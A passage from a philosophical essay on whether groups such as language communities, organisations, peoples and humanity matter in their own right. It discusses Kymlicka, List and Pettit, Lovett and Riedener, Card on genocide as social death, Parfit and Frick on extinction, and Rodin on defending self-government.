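Newman also thinks Kymlicka's distinction is too rigid. Suppose an Indigenous language is in danger partly because some members of the group prefer to study a language that will earn them more money. If requiring them to study the Indigenous language could save it and the culture, Newman thinks it would be wrong to rule this out in every case. If the language will die anyway, the requirement may be unjustifiable.

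An individualist can agree with him. One family choosing an English school will not noticeably harm French, but 100,000 families might. Perhaps Claire would rather have all French-speaking families, including her own, use French schools than have everyone choose freely and French decline. If so, the law gives her something she wants and could not get alone. If she doesn't care about French at all, the law burdens her for the sake of her neighbours, as taxes often do. The burden is fairly small by Taylor's standards, because she can still speak English at home, publish in it or hire a tutor. The Indigenous pupils in Newman's example may have to give up much more.

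Whether even a small burden is fair depends partly on why English pays better. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka complains that disputes about whether Western individualism suits other societies often distract people from larger questions of justice between cultural groups. If employers have put French speakers at a disadvantage, they have helped create the choice Claire faces, and the government could regulate them instead of her. Another law Taylor describes required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French. Such a law also has drawbacks, but it gives parents less reason to want English schools. Similarly, if the hospitals and employers around the valley began to use its language, the children there might no longer do better by assimilating.

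Claire's daughter may one day ask why she could not go to the English school. Her teacher can tell her that many of her neighbours want to go on living in French, which they can do only if most families do too. She may not think this reason is good enough, but it does appeal to what people want. If the survival of French made nobody better off, the teacher could say only that the French-speaking community mattered in itself, and it is hard to believe that this would justify denying her even a small advantage.

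## Can an organised group be wronged in its own right?

Unlike a language community, a university can sign contracts and pass motions. When someone breaks a promise to a university, people say he has let the university down, and they seem to mean the institution rather than the people who work there. If an organisation has its own views and aims, perhaps it can also have its own complaints.

### A view that most members reject

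Suppose three trustees run a small theatre. They have agreed to move if the old building is unsafe (p) and the theatre can afford to leave (q), but not otherwise. They vote as follows.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Bill | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each trustee is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". A theatre that announced all three results would be hard to deal with. To avoid this, the trustees could vote only on p and on q, and accept whatever follows. The theatre's official view would then be that both conditions hold, and it would start packing, although two of its three trustees think it should stay.

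The theatre can even hold a view that none of its trustees shares. Suppose they add a third condition, that a suitable building is available, and each trustee doubts a different one of the three. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, but all three believe the theatre should not move.

Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. A group's attitudes depend on those of its members, but we can't always find out what the group thinks about a question by asking what most members think about it. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) defines an agent as a system that has belief-like states representing how things are, has desire-like states setting its aims, and can act on the two together. The shoppers in a supermarket don't form such a system. Two friends carrying a piano downstairs don't either, since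 we can explain what they do by the intentions of each. But economists often explain how a company behaves by treating the company itself as having beliefs and aims, and List thinks we should normally take our best theories literally.

Agency in this sense is not enough for moral standing. A simple robot may have it, and List allows that even a thermostat might, although we gain little by describing a thermostat that way. But a thermostat cannot be wronged. List and Pettit also think that organised groups can be persons, because they can take on obligations and hold others to theirs. But they would give these groups only rights that benefit individuals. A company's right to make contracts is easy to defend on this basis, but it is harder to defend the right to spend freely on election campaigns, which the US Supreme Court recognised in *Citizens United* (2010).

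### Corporate persons and hockey teams

Peter French held that companies are full members of the moral community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a company's stated policies and its rules about who decides what allow it to form intentions and revise them in response to moral criticism.

Critics replied that companies would then have rights that hardly anyone thinks they should have. *Zombies Incorporated*, which reports that French eventually gave up the original version of his view, develops this reply with several examples. In one, a country's president has to settle a pay dispute. Granting a pay rise would satisfy the workers' desires exactly as much as refusing it would satisfy the companies', and the decision has no other important effects. It seems obvious that the workers should get their rise. In another, a coal company pollutes more than its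 share and misleads the public about the climate. It would be acceptable to close the company down or split it up, but monstrous to kill or mutilate a person who had done as much damage.

The pay dispute is the better test because it sets the companies' desires directly against those of people. It is hard to ignore the shareholders, but once we do, there is very little reason to side with the companies.

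In Dwight Newman's theory, a group can have rights without being an agent. The groups that can have them include churches, cultural communities and even hockey teams. Such a group has central values and a structure that marks it off from others, and its interests are whatever makes its life go better as the group it is. The group has a right when these interests are important enough to place others under a duty. For instance, a league official who fixes a match may violate a right that belongs to the losing team but to none of its players.

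In this sense an organised group clearly can be wronged in its own right, because the group itself holds the right. But as with the linguistic minority that wants its own schools, the fact that the group holds the right doesn't explain why the right matters. An individualist can say that it matters because of the people who play or watch hockey.

### What we seem to owe to organisations

*Group agents and moral status* (Lovett and Riedener, 2021) begins with four cases. In the first, Goldman Sachs demands the vote because other excluded groups have won it. In the second, a lawyer for Standard Oil begs a judge not to break up the company, because it has the same right to life as a human being. Both requests seem absurd. But suppose you promise the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme by October, then do nothing because you would like a holiday. You seem to have wronged the university.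 Or suppose the Galveston Orphans Home took you in after your parents died and gave you a wonderful childhood. If it is now short of money, you seem to owe it some help.

It is puzzling that organisations would have claims to promises and gratitude but not to votes or life. The simplest individualist explanation is that we owe the promises and gratitude to particular members. Lovett and Riedener think this fails, partly because members come and go. Everyone who looked after you in Galveston may have left by now. If you owed your gratitude to them, you would have no reason to help the home, but you still seem to owe it to the home.

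The members may also never have acquired these claims. On a common view, we owe gratitude only to those who do more than their duty, and the orphanage staff may just have been doing their jobs. That view is open to doubt, since people often feel they owe something to a kind nurse who did no more than her job. But the same problem arises with promises. The official who accepted your promise did so for Oxford, not for herself, so you haven't promised her anything.

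Finally, repaying the members doesn't seem to settle a debt to the group. You could send flowers to every social worker in Galveston and still have done nothing for the orphanage, and if you let Oxford down, giving its professors wine doesn't make up for it.

Perhaps, then, organisations have these claims because of what they themselves are like. Lovett and Riedener reply that the usual theories of moral standing give organisations either too many claims or too few. If rational agency is what matters, we interfere with Goldman Sachs's agency when we deny it a vote, and we end Standard Oil's when we break it up. If well-being is what matters, and it consists in getting what one wants, a company has well-being, and being broken up is presumably bad for it. If well-being requires consciousness, a company has none, and we can't wrong it even by breaking promises to it.

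A collectivist could combine the two theories, so that agency gives a group a claim to gratitude and to have promises kept, while only well-being gives it a claim to life and the vote. Lovett and Riedener find this arbitrary, because if breaking a promise to a company disrespects its agency, destroying the company surely does too. They admit that they can't examine every possible combination.

A collectivist might do better to say that organisations have all the same claims as people, but much weaker ones. On this view, Standard Oil had a right to exist, but its customers' interest in fair prices outweighed it. This fits the common belief that we shouldn't break up a harmless company on a whim, but it fits the other cases less well. Goldman Sachs doesn't seem to have even a weak claim to vote, and a promise to a university doesn't seem much less binding than a promise to a person.

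### An interest in acting together

Lovett and Riedener's own solution is that organisations have no moral standing, but that we should often treat them as if they had some, because of an interest their members have. Like Newman, they think a weighty enough interest gives rise to a claim, though they count only legitimate interests. An organisation has no interests of the relevant kind, since it has no well-being. But people have an interest in doing things well together. Someone who runs a good restaurant with her friends has a part in something they achieve as a group, as well as a good restaurant and time with her friends. This is good for her only if she takes part willingly, so an enslaved cook in the same kitchen would not benefit in this way.

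If you break your promise to Oxford, the university can't rely on its plans, and you set back its members' interest in being part of a university that works. The people who work there now have this interest even if they arrived after you made the promise or never personally accepted it. Since their interest is in the university's success, compensation should go to the university. The theory therefore accounts for all the features of the promise that were problems for the simpler explanation.

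It also explains why the other two claims fail. A banker may want Goldman Sachs to have a vote, but everyone else has a stronger interest in denying him that extra influence. John D. Rockefeller had an interest in the survival of Standard Oil, his great project, but his competitors and customers had stronger interests in breaking it up.

Gratitude needs an additional step. Staff in the office that issues driving licences might be pleased if you gave it money, but your interest in keeping your money normally outweighs theirs. Lovett and Riedener argue that the orphanage is different because it benefited you through its care for children, which is what makes it valuable. You therefore ought to want it to do well. If you don't, your interest in keeping your money is not fully legitimate and can't outweigh the staff's interest.

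This is an ingenious solution, but the interest it relies on may be too slight. Oxford has thousands of staff. A librarian or a chemist gains very little from the success of one graduate programme in another department, and you may care much more about your holiday. The few people who would have worked on the programme may have a strong enough claim, but then you would again owe the promise to particular members. We could instead add up everybody's slight interest, as Raz did with the pedestrians who want safe walkways, but we would then have to say who holds a claim that no single member has. Preda thought this could not be done satisfactorily.

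A broken promise can also turn out well. Suppose that because you did nothing, a colleague set up a better programme than yours would have been. Your breach has helped the university to succeed, but its officers may still complain that they should have decided whether to release you. An interest in success doesn't explain this complaint, but an interest in deciding things together, through procedures that the members accept, explains it much better. Lovett and Riedener mention a similar theory based on autonomy and prefer their own, but the autonomy theory seems to explain this case better.

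Another difficulty concerns Lovett and Riedener's explanation of why acting together is good for people. They think large organisations are capable of an especially impressive kind of agency. An orphanage, for example, can look after thousands of children over a century, which no individual could do. They think this agency is valuable in itself, as the Grand Canyon is, even if it is good for no one. They also think we benefit from taking part in valuable things. *Zombies Incorporated* objects that complex and sophisticated action is not intrinsically valuable.

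Accepting the premise also means conceding something to collectivists, since it gives some of what groups do a value that doesn't depend on individuals. But the solution probably doesn't need it. Friends can benefit from running a restaurant together even if the existence of complicated restaurants doesn't make the world better. Lovett and Riedener use the premise partly to explain why we seem to owe more to a university than to an informal club of anime fans. We could instead explain this by the fact that more people depend on the university, and that the fans have no procedure for accepting a promise.

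The interest in acting together also can't explain everything we seem to owe to organisations. Lovett and Riedener say that people forced to work for an autocratic state gain nothing from their part in what it does, so breaking a promise to that state doesn't wrong them in this way. But a visitor who promises to pay a state hospital there for an operation and then leaves the country without paying has done something wrong, even if none of the doctors works there willingly, because other patients need the hospital to have money for their own operations. Lovett and Riedener can accept this, since they don't claim that the interest in acting together is the only one that matters. The more of these individual interests we take into account, the less reason we have to think that the organisation itself has a complaint.

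### Could an organisation be conscious?

All this would change if organisations had experiences. In a 2015 article, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. A materialist thinks that whether something is conscious depends on how its matter is organised. As List reports it, materialists need a criterion for consciousness broad enough to include both small mammals and highly intelligent aliens, whose bodies might be very unlike ours. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States would probably meet such a criterion, because it takes in and combines enormous amounts of information, monitors itself, and has long responded to its surroundings in sophisticated ways.

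List agrees that groups can be conscious in the sense of being aware of things. The FBI may be aware of a fact that is on record and that agents can retrieve and act on. His own university has something like sleep, when the offices close for the holidays and respond only to emergencies. But none of this shows that there is anything it is like to be the FBI, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache.

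List's doubts about group experience come from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another. In a simple version of the measure, we divide the system in two, set one part at random, and see how uncertain the other part's next state becomes. We then repeat this in the opposite direction and add the results. Tononi uses the division that makes the parts look most independent, after an adjustment that favours parts of similar size, and calls the total for that division Φ (phi).

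For example, suppose 1,000 switches form a ring, and each copies the previous position of the switch on its left. If we cut the ring into two equal arcs, only one switch in each arc depends on the other arc. Each of these two switches contributes one bit of uncertainty, so Φ is 2 bits. Φ would still be only 2 bits for a ring of a million switches. A system can therefore be very large without being highly integrated. This may be why the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, seems to contribute nothing to our consciousness.

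List expects real organisations to score low because their departments mostly run independently, half the board would still behave fairly sensibly if the other half began voting at random, and most of the thinking happens inside individual heads. He suspects that a company would score far below a mouse. The theory also holds that when one system contains another, only the more integrated one is conscious, so the members' consciousness would rule out the group's. Schwitzgebel rejects that part of the theory. *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) notes that List's co-author, Pettit, does endorse some mild form of group consciousness.

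List makes his argument conditional on a controversial theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that does nothing but mechanical number-crunching and has a very high Φ, though it doesn't seem at all conscious. This doesn't damage List's argument, which requires only that nothing can be highly conscious without a high Φ. But on a rival theory, a system is conscious if it has a central workspace that collects information and sends it out again, and List accepts that an organisation could meet that condition. His argument therefore gives us some reason, though not a conclusive one, to doubt that companies have experiences.

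*Zombies Incorporated* offers a quicker argument that companies probably feel nothing. If they could feel fear or shame, it would matter if we punished them too harshly, and it doesn't. But it seems we would need to know whether companies have feelings before we could judge whether harsh punishment matters. People have often treated animals harshly without worrying about it, and their lack of concern was no evidence that the animals felt no pain.

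If Schwitzgebel is right, value individualists would have to count the United States as an individual, as McTaggart was ready to do with a conscious universe. The country would matter for the same reason a rabbit does, because it has experiences. A church or trade union without experiences would have no stronger claim to matter in itself than before. The practical consequences could still be alarming. If Standard Oil was conscious, breaking it up may have been more like killing someone than the judges thought.

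### Duties without standing

Some philosophers think value individualism faces a problem even if organisations feel nothing. Couto (2021), in the journal *Philosophia*, begins with the liberal aim of keeping people's basic rights secure over many years. A supreme court can't do this if it counts votes on every question, since it may contradict itself as the theatre did. It also can't do this if the judges take turns deciding alone, because the law will vary with the judge. Couto argues that the court must decide as a body, stick to its earlier rulings and accept what follows from them. If so, the court has a moral duty that no individual judge could fulfil.

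This doesn't yet contradict value individualism, since the duty exists for the sake of the people whose rights the court protects. But Couto thinks it makes the position unstable. If a court's ability to reason and act is enough to give it duties, it is hard to see why that ability shouldn't also give it rights. The philosopher Frank Hindriks had raised this problem for List and Pettit, arguing that if a certain kind of agency entitles individuals to vote, it should also entitle groups that have it. List can answer that the most important rights require consciousness. Couto finds this answer arbitrary for voting rights, which seem to depend more on the ability to deliberate than to feel.

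A good reply is that having a duty requires being able to understand and do what it demands, while being owed something for one's own sake requires having something to lose. Babies have a great deal to lose but no duties, so we already accept that one can meet the second condition without the first. A court that isn't conscious would be the opposite case, since it would have duties but nothing to lose.

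Voting is less of a problem than it looks, because it seems to require both judgement and a life that can go well or badly for the voter. A vote lets people use their own judgement about laws that will affect how their lives go. A two-year-old lacks the judgement, and an unconscious bank lacks such a life even if its judgement is excellent. This reply won't satisfy someone who believes that reason alone entitles a being to a say, but that belief was already hard to combine with value individualism because of Rovane's group persons.

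Other individualists have reason to welcome the idea that groups have duties. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that we may sometimes need to hold an organisation responsible because the individuals involved are not responsible enough to account for the harm. Suppose an oil company ruins a stretch of coast through a long series of small oversights, none serious enough to deserve more than a reprimand. The company should compensate the fishermen who can no longer work. If this drives it out of business, we may feel sorry for the clerks who lose their jobs and the pensioners who had invested in it, but we needn't also feel sorry for the company.

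## Is destroying a people, or humanity, worse than the deaths it involves?

A company's staff can look for other jobs after it closes, but when killers destroy a people, its members usually die. Those deaths are terrible whether or not groups matter in themselves. So to find out whether the end of the people makes the crime worse, we have to compare crimes with the same number of deaths.

Suppose one gang murders 1,000 unconnected people who live in different countries. Another gang murders the last 1,000 members of a people because they belong to it. Both groups of victims are of similar ages, have equally good lives ahead of them and die equally quickly. Many of us would still think the second crime is worse. *Collective action and the peculiar evil of genocide* (2006) describes a common intuition that genocide is much worse than other mass murder, but adds that the obvious differences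 between the two don't explain why.

A value collectivist can say that the second crime has 1,001 victims, because the people itself is one of them. A value individualist has to explain the difference by what happens to individuals, or deny that there is one.

### The group as a target

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" from the Greek for a race or tribe and the Latin for killing. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, Lemkin (1944) used it for the destruction of a nation or an ethnic group, whether by mass killing or by a coordinated attack on the foundations of its life. Many of his examples from the German occupation involve no killing. In Luxembourg, people with foreign first names had to take German ones. In the Polish areas that Germany annexed, Poles needed the governor's permission to marry each other, and he refused it as a matter of principle. A Polish savings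 bank repaid deposits only to customers who could prove their German origin.

Lemkin held that genocide is directed against the national group "as an entity", and in *Genocide a modern crime* he called the attack on individuals "only secondary". An occupying government that confiscates the houses of people who have left the country may violate only their property rights, but if it takes houses from people solely because they are Poles, Jews or Czechs, it also weakens their nation.

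This does not imply value collectivism, although it sounds like it, because a crime's target need not be its victim. Someone who burns down a library targets the library but wrongs its owners and readers. Similarly, people who plan to destroy the Poles as a nation target the nation, but that doesn't settle whether a nation can be wronged.

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) made genocide a separate crime. It covers five kinds of act: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births, and forcibly moving children to another group. These acts count as genocide only if the perpetrators intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part. According to the United Nations' *Definitions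 of Genocide and Related Crimes*, the target must therefore be the group, not its members as individuals.

The words "as such" describe the killers' intention, and every act the law forbids is done to individual people. The law is also odd in some ways if its purpose is to protect groups for their own sake. Destroying a culture is not enough for genocide, though it can end a people as surely as a massacre can, and political groups are not protected. Yet the killers need only intend to destroy a substantial part of a group, so a court can find that genocide took place even though the group survived. A collectivist can fairly reply that the definition was a compromise between governments, but that makes it weak evidence about what matters in itself.

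### Social death

In *Genocide and Social Death*, the philosopher Claudia Card (2003) offers an individualist explanation of what is special about genocide. She starts from the fact that people's lives get much of their meaning from relationships, including those with earlier and later generations, and from the practices and institutions that support these relationships. She calls this social vitality, and a person who loses it undergoes social death. The term "social death" comes from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. Slave societies barely recognised slaves' ties even to their own parents and children, and Patterson called people born into this condition "natally alienated".

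Genocide can inflict social death without killing anyone. Suppose a state sterilises the women of a minority and sends their existing children to distant boarding schools. The parents may live to be 80, but they will have nobody to pass their knowledge on to. In other cases social death comes before physical death. The Nazi government made German Jews stateless, stopped them from owning property, earning a living and using public transport, and separated families on arrival at the camps. Card thinks that those who died this way had already suffered a harm that a list of murders, rapes and thefts would leave out.

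She denies that genocide differs from other crimes in having "a different kind of victim, namely, groups". She holds that the victims are individuals, who suffer social death because of the group they belong to, and that talk of targeting groups is a convenient shorthand.

The philosopher Lawrence Thomas argued that the Holocaust did not natally alienate Jews from Judaism, because Judaism's central traditions survived. Card replies that we should ask whether individual victims could keep up their connection to those traditions. A woman whose village was murdered may remember every prayer but have nobody to say them with. Full synagogues in New York may comfort her, but they can't restore the community she lost.

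*Social death and the loss of a ‘world’* (2017) explores Card's idea through interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan who had moved to Britain or the United States. It finds the idea valuable for understanding the harm they suffered. Interviews like these are good evidence of what survivors lose, but they can't show whether the group has lost something too.

*Clarifying the concept of genocide* (Abed 2006) cites Card, as well as Margalit and Raz, who thought that encompassing groups matter because of what membership does for people. Together, the two accounts suggest a test. If social death is a harm to persons, someone should be able to suffer it while her group survives, and a group should be able to end without anyone suffering it. Both seem possible. Card argues that Jewish children whom strangers raised as Christians suffered a degree of social death if they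 lost a vital connection to Judaism and never formed one with Christianity, even though Judaism survived. Conversely, a people can disappear through willing assimilation while every member always feels at home in some community.

Card also says that not every group can be a target of genocide. She excludes short-lived political groups and specialised cultural ones because they contribute too little to their members' identity. This reason is about the members, which would be strange if the harm of genocide were a harm to the group.

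Her account has more trouble with the 1,000 members of a people if the gang kills them all in their sleep, because they go to bed with their social vitality intact and die before they can lose it. Card thinks that when mobile killing units wiped out villages on the Eastern Front without warning, the murders produced "sudden social death" before the physical deaths, and deprived the villagers of control over their vital interests and of any chance to mourn. But it is hard to identify a moment at which the sleepers are socially dead, and if the unconnected victims also die in their sleep, they have no chance to mourn either.

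A better answer draws on Card's remark that vital interests can extend across generations and so survive a person's death. A man might spend forty years teaching his grandchildren to build boats. If he alone dies, they can go on building them. If the gang also kills the grandchildren and everyone else who knew how he did it, much of what he lived for is lost. Most of the unconnected victims, by contrast, leave behind children, friends or colleagues who will carry on something of theirs. This explains why the second crime may be worse without adding another victim. The explanation assumes that events after a person's death can be bad for that person, which some philosophers deny.

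### Motives and mourners

Perhaps the second crime seems worse because the killers murder people for being what they are. But suppose the first gang chooses its 1,000 victims because they are disabled, and regards disabled people as vermin. Its motive is just as vile, but no people is destroyed. *Collective action and the peculiar evil of genocide* suggests that many genocides show an evil will that the perpetrators hold collectively. This fits governments that organise massacres, but the first gang also acts together, so it could have such a will too.

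We can set motives aside by considering deaths that nobody caused. Suppose an avalanche kills the last 1,000 members of a people in their valley, and other avalanches kill 1,000 unconnected skiers. Anyone who still thinks the first disaster is worse must have a reason other than motives. Motives may affect how much we should blame and punish killers, but they don't change what the dead have lost. Card seems to agree that motives are not essential, since she also counts a mass murder as genocidal if the end of such a group was only reasonably foreseeable.

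In the original example, survivors lose more in total when the victims are unconnected, even though survivors' losses seem a more promising explanation of why destroying a people is worse. If each of the 1,000 unconnected victims leaves ten close relatives and friends, there will be 10,000 mourners. When the last 1,000 members of a people die together, most of those who would have mourned them are dead too.

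Real genocides differ because they nearly always leave survivors. Suppose the gang kills 1,000 members of a people of 1,200. Each of the other 200 has lost almost everyone she knew, including the people who would have helped her bear it. Card describes Holocaust survivors who lost their families, their villages and their way of life, and some who could have no more children because of medical experiments in the camps. If fifty people die in fifty families, each family has neighbours who can bring food and look after the children. When one woman loses fifty people and all her neighbours, her loss is probably much worse than fifty times an ordinary bereavement. So the effects on survivors may explain a great deal about real genocides, though not about a case where everyone dies.

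Others look for the loss outside the group. *An Alternative Approach to the Harm of Genocide* proposes that genocide damages humankind, and claims as an advantage of this view that it would help justify foreign intervention and trials in any country's courts. *On the Harm of Genocide* (Kucharski 2017) argues that no single culture expresses everything about how human beings can live well, so when one disappears, we all lose a way to understand ourselves. The Convention's preamble also refers to "great losses on humanity".

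An individualist can accept these claims if "humankind" means all the people in it. But most of those people lose little. A bus driver in Lima who has never heard of the murdered people will hardly miss their songs, and it would be strange if losses like his were the main thing wrong with genocide. We also don't need such losses to justify intervention, since other countries could have good reason to stop the first gang too.

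### Does this rank the victims?

Any view on which the second crime is worse faces an objection. Suppose the gangs have not yet attacked, and rescuers can save either 950 members of the threatened people, enough for it to continue, or 1,000 unconnected people. If the end of the people makes its members' deaths 10% worse, losing the 950 is as bad as losing 1,045 others, so the rescuers should save the 950. Fifty more people will then die than if the rescuers had saved the 1,000. The families of the 1,000 could complain that the rescuers abandoned them for not belonging to the right sort of group.

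A collectivist can reply that every person's life counts the same and that something else is also at stake, as it would be if one of the two places had a hospital. An individualist who follows Card can say that members of the threatened people have more to lose. Torturing someone before killing her harms her more than only killing her would, but this doesn't imply that her life was worth more than other people's. These replies answer the charge that such views treat some people as superior. On either view, though, the rescuers will still go to the smaller number, and the fifty families may not care which justification is given.

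It may be better to say that the end of a people adds something bad but, like the sore throat in Bourguignon and Mossé's example, too little to compete with anyone's chance of living. We could then condemn genocide as a distinct crime without giving its potential victims priority in a rescue. Card says the harm of genocide is ethically distinct from that of other crimes. She questions the assumption that it is no worse, but doesn't claim that it is worse.

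Collectivists who want to give the group more weight also have to consider the case of its last member. Suppose a people has dwindled to one old man, and a burglar who knows nothing about this shoots him. The people ends with him, but few of us would think the burglar's act far worse than if he had shot the old man's neighbour instead. The collectivist may answer that the people really ended earlier, when the man had no one left with whom to live as a member of it. That is sensible, but it makes the people's existence depend on what its members can do together, which an individualist already has reason to care about.

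### The last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone would kill only 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

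His reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Suppose the 80 million survivors and their descendants only replaced themselves and lived for 80 years each. A million people would be born every year, or a million billion over a billion years, which is more than 120,000 times as many as the 99% war would kill.

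Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of so much happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would object because the highest achievements probably lie in the future. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly, but others will live on after them.

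Value individualists disagree about whether the lives that would never happen count as a loss. On the particular-person version, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for some particular person who exists at some time. On the impersonal version, a happy life makes the world better even though nobody would have missed out if it had never begun. Both versions locate all value in individual lives. Someone who takes a position between them to deal with the non-identity problem might accept that it is worse if people with hard lives exist instead of other people with easy ones, but deny that it is worse if nobody exists.

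The particular-person version fits what most of us think about having children, that a couple who decide against a third child don't wrong that child. But it makes it hard to agree with Parfit, since the extra harm of the war that kills everyone is then mainly the deaths of another 80 million people. The impersonal version supports Parfit's judgement, but it also implies that a government should prefer reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million to saving 100 million people who are alive today. If a million billion future lives count fully, that reduction is worth a billion lives on average.

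The idea that adding a happy person is neutral, neither good nor bad in itself, also faces a technical difficulty. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) discusses an objection of this kind from the philosopher John Broome. To illustrate it, we can imagine a woman called Dora who might have a child, and use numbers for how well their lives go, where any life above zero is worth living.

| | Dora | Her child |
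|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | never born |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If adding the child is neutral, B is not worse than A. C seems better than B, because the total is higher and the two share it equally. So C can't be worse than A, because then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. But C differs from A only in that Dora is 2 points worse off and the child exists, so an addition that was supposed to be neutral has cancelled out a harm to Dora. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy. Someone who wants to keep neutrality might say that Dora has a complaint about C when A was possible, whatever we think about B, but then how good an outcome is may depend on what else could have happened.

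Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think we have a strong reason not to create a child who would be in constant agony. But some of a million billion future lives would surely be dreadful. If those lives count against the future and the happy ones don't count in favour of it, the painless extinction of humanity seems good. Few people with a particular-person view want this conclusion, so they need another reason to want humanity to survive.

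### Humanity for its own sake

Frick offers such a reason. He suggests that humanity has final, or inherent, value, and rejects the idea that we should keep it going to increase the number of happy lives. People who value something for its own sake need not want as much of it as possible. If I value a friendship, I will try to keep it going, but I needn't make as many friends as I can. If humanity is valuable in a similar way, we have reason to ensure its survival but no reason to make it larger. This would explain why it is fine for one couple to stop at two children but would be terrible if everyone became infertile.

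Whether this counts as value collectivism depends on what "humanity" is. Frick imagines a future in which each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that any earlier generation existed. He says the human species would survive, but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that remarks like this make humanity seem like "some corporate entity, independent of its constituent parts".

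We can also read Frick's example in a less mysterious way. In his imagined future, nobody finishes a proof that someone else began, or sings a song that her great-grandmother wrote. A relation between human lives is missing, and we can regret this without believing in a being called Humanity that has lost something. On this reading, humanity may have inherent value without having moral standing. This would still contradict value individualism if humanity's value doesn't come from what it contributes to anyone's life.

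In a 2017 article, Finneron-Burns used contractualism to assess four reasons why causing human extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychologically. She accepted only the last two, because someone who will never exist can't object on her own behalf, and the loss of civilisation isn't by itself a complaint that any particular person has. If everyone alive agreed to have no more children, and nobody was distressed by it, contractualism would give us little reason to think they had done wrong.

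Frick and Finneron-Burns had both denied that potential people missing out on lives worth living makes extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) respond by focusing on the assumptions about merely possible people that the two share. The issue is whether someone can be harmed by never existing. If so, potential people could have a complaint about extinction. But we would then need to explain why a childless couple does nothing wrong, although they deny life to every child they could have had. Perhaps the couple's interest in how they live outweighs those complaints, but it is hard to say how many complaints there are, or whose they are.

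Frick and Finneron-Burns disagree less than they seem to. Finneron-Burns asks which acts would wrong people, while Frick asks what reasons we have to want humanity to survive. If the last owner of a great painting burns it because she is cold, she may wrong nobody, but we can still wish she had burned something else. Finneron-Burns could in principle say that a peaceful end to humanity may also wrong nobody, and that we can still wish for humanity to survive.

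Samuel Scheffler suggested another way in which extinction would matter to people alive now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagined that we learn the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after our own deaths, and also a world where everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early in the infertile world, yet he thought many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist may see little point in starting research on a cancer drug that will take fifty years to develop, and even people who play music or write history may find it harder to care. Scheffler pointed out that we live fairly cheerfully knowing that everyone now alive will die, so in one respect the future existence of strangers matters more to us than the survival of the people we know.

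This gives a particular-person individualist a larger complaint than pain or distress. If Scheffler is right, the last generation can have long and healthy lives and still lose much of what would have made those lives worth living. But this explanation covers only people who live near the end, since few of us find our work pointless because the Earth will become uninhabitable in a billion years. And the scientist presumably despairs because she wanted to cure future patients for their sake, or thought medicine worth continuing. Her despair shows that she already values the future, so it can't be the whole reason the future is valuable.

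Frick's view and the impersonal version of individualism differ over a future with just as many happy lives but no human beings. Suppose we all freely stop having children, and the last human dies peacefully at 95. Descendants of today's octopuses then take over the Earth. They live as many lives as our descendants would have, just as happily, and have their own music and mathematics. The impersonal individualist has no reason to think this is worse than human survival. Neither does the particular-person individualist, provided the last humans don't mind. Frick can say that something valuable has been lost, and many of us would feel he was right. But suppose the octopuses also learn to read our books, finish our proofs and play our string quartets, and do all this slightly better than we did. The loss then seems much smaller, even though humans are still extinct, so perhaps we wanted to save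 our work rather than our species.

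## What is wrong with ending a people's self-government if nobody is otherwise harmed?

A people can also lose something while all its members go on living much as before. Imagine that a larger country lands troops on an island republic with about a million voters, occupies the ministries and announces that it will now govern the island. Its soldiers have orders to kill only people who resist, but no one resists, so no one dies. The islanders keep their homes, jobs, language and churches, but their laws now come from a governor whom foreigners appoint.

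Forty years later, the colonial government has built good hospitals and honest courts, and most islanders are healthier and richer than they would have been under their own politicians. Many like the present governor. Most of us would still say that the larger country did something wrong that morning, and perhaps that it is still doing so. A value collectivist can say that it has wronged the islanders as a people, but a value individualist has to explain how it has wronged them as individuals, and it isn't obvious what they have lost.

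### May the islanders fight?

Most people think the islanders would have been justified in fighting, and international law would have allowed it. *War and Self-Defense* (Rodin 2004), published by the Carnegie Council, summarises a 2002 book that challenged this belief. Rodin considers two ways to justify national defence. The first treats a defensive war as many people exercising their individual rights of self-defence together. But killing in self-defence must be proportionate to the threat, and a bloodless invasion threatens nobody's life. The second holds that the state has its own right of defence, as a person does. We then have to say what makes a state worth killing for. If it is the order the state keeps, the invader can keep order too. If it is the special character of the country's common life, that character may be cruel, yet we usually think that even badly governed countries may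 repel invaders.

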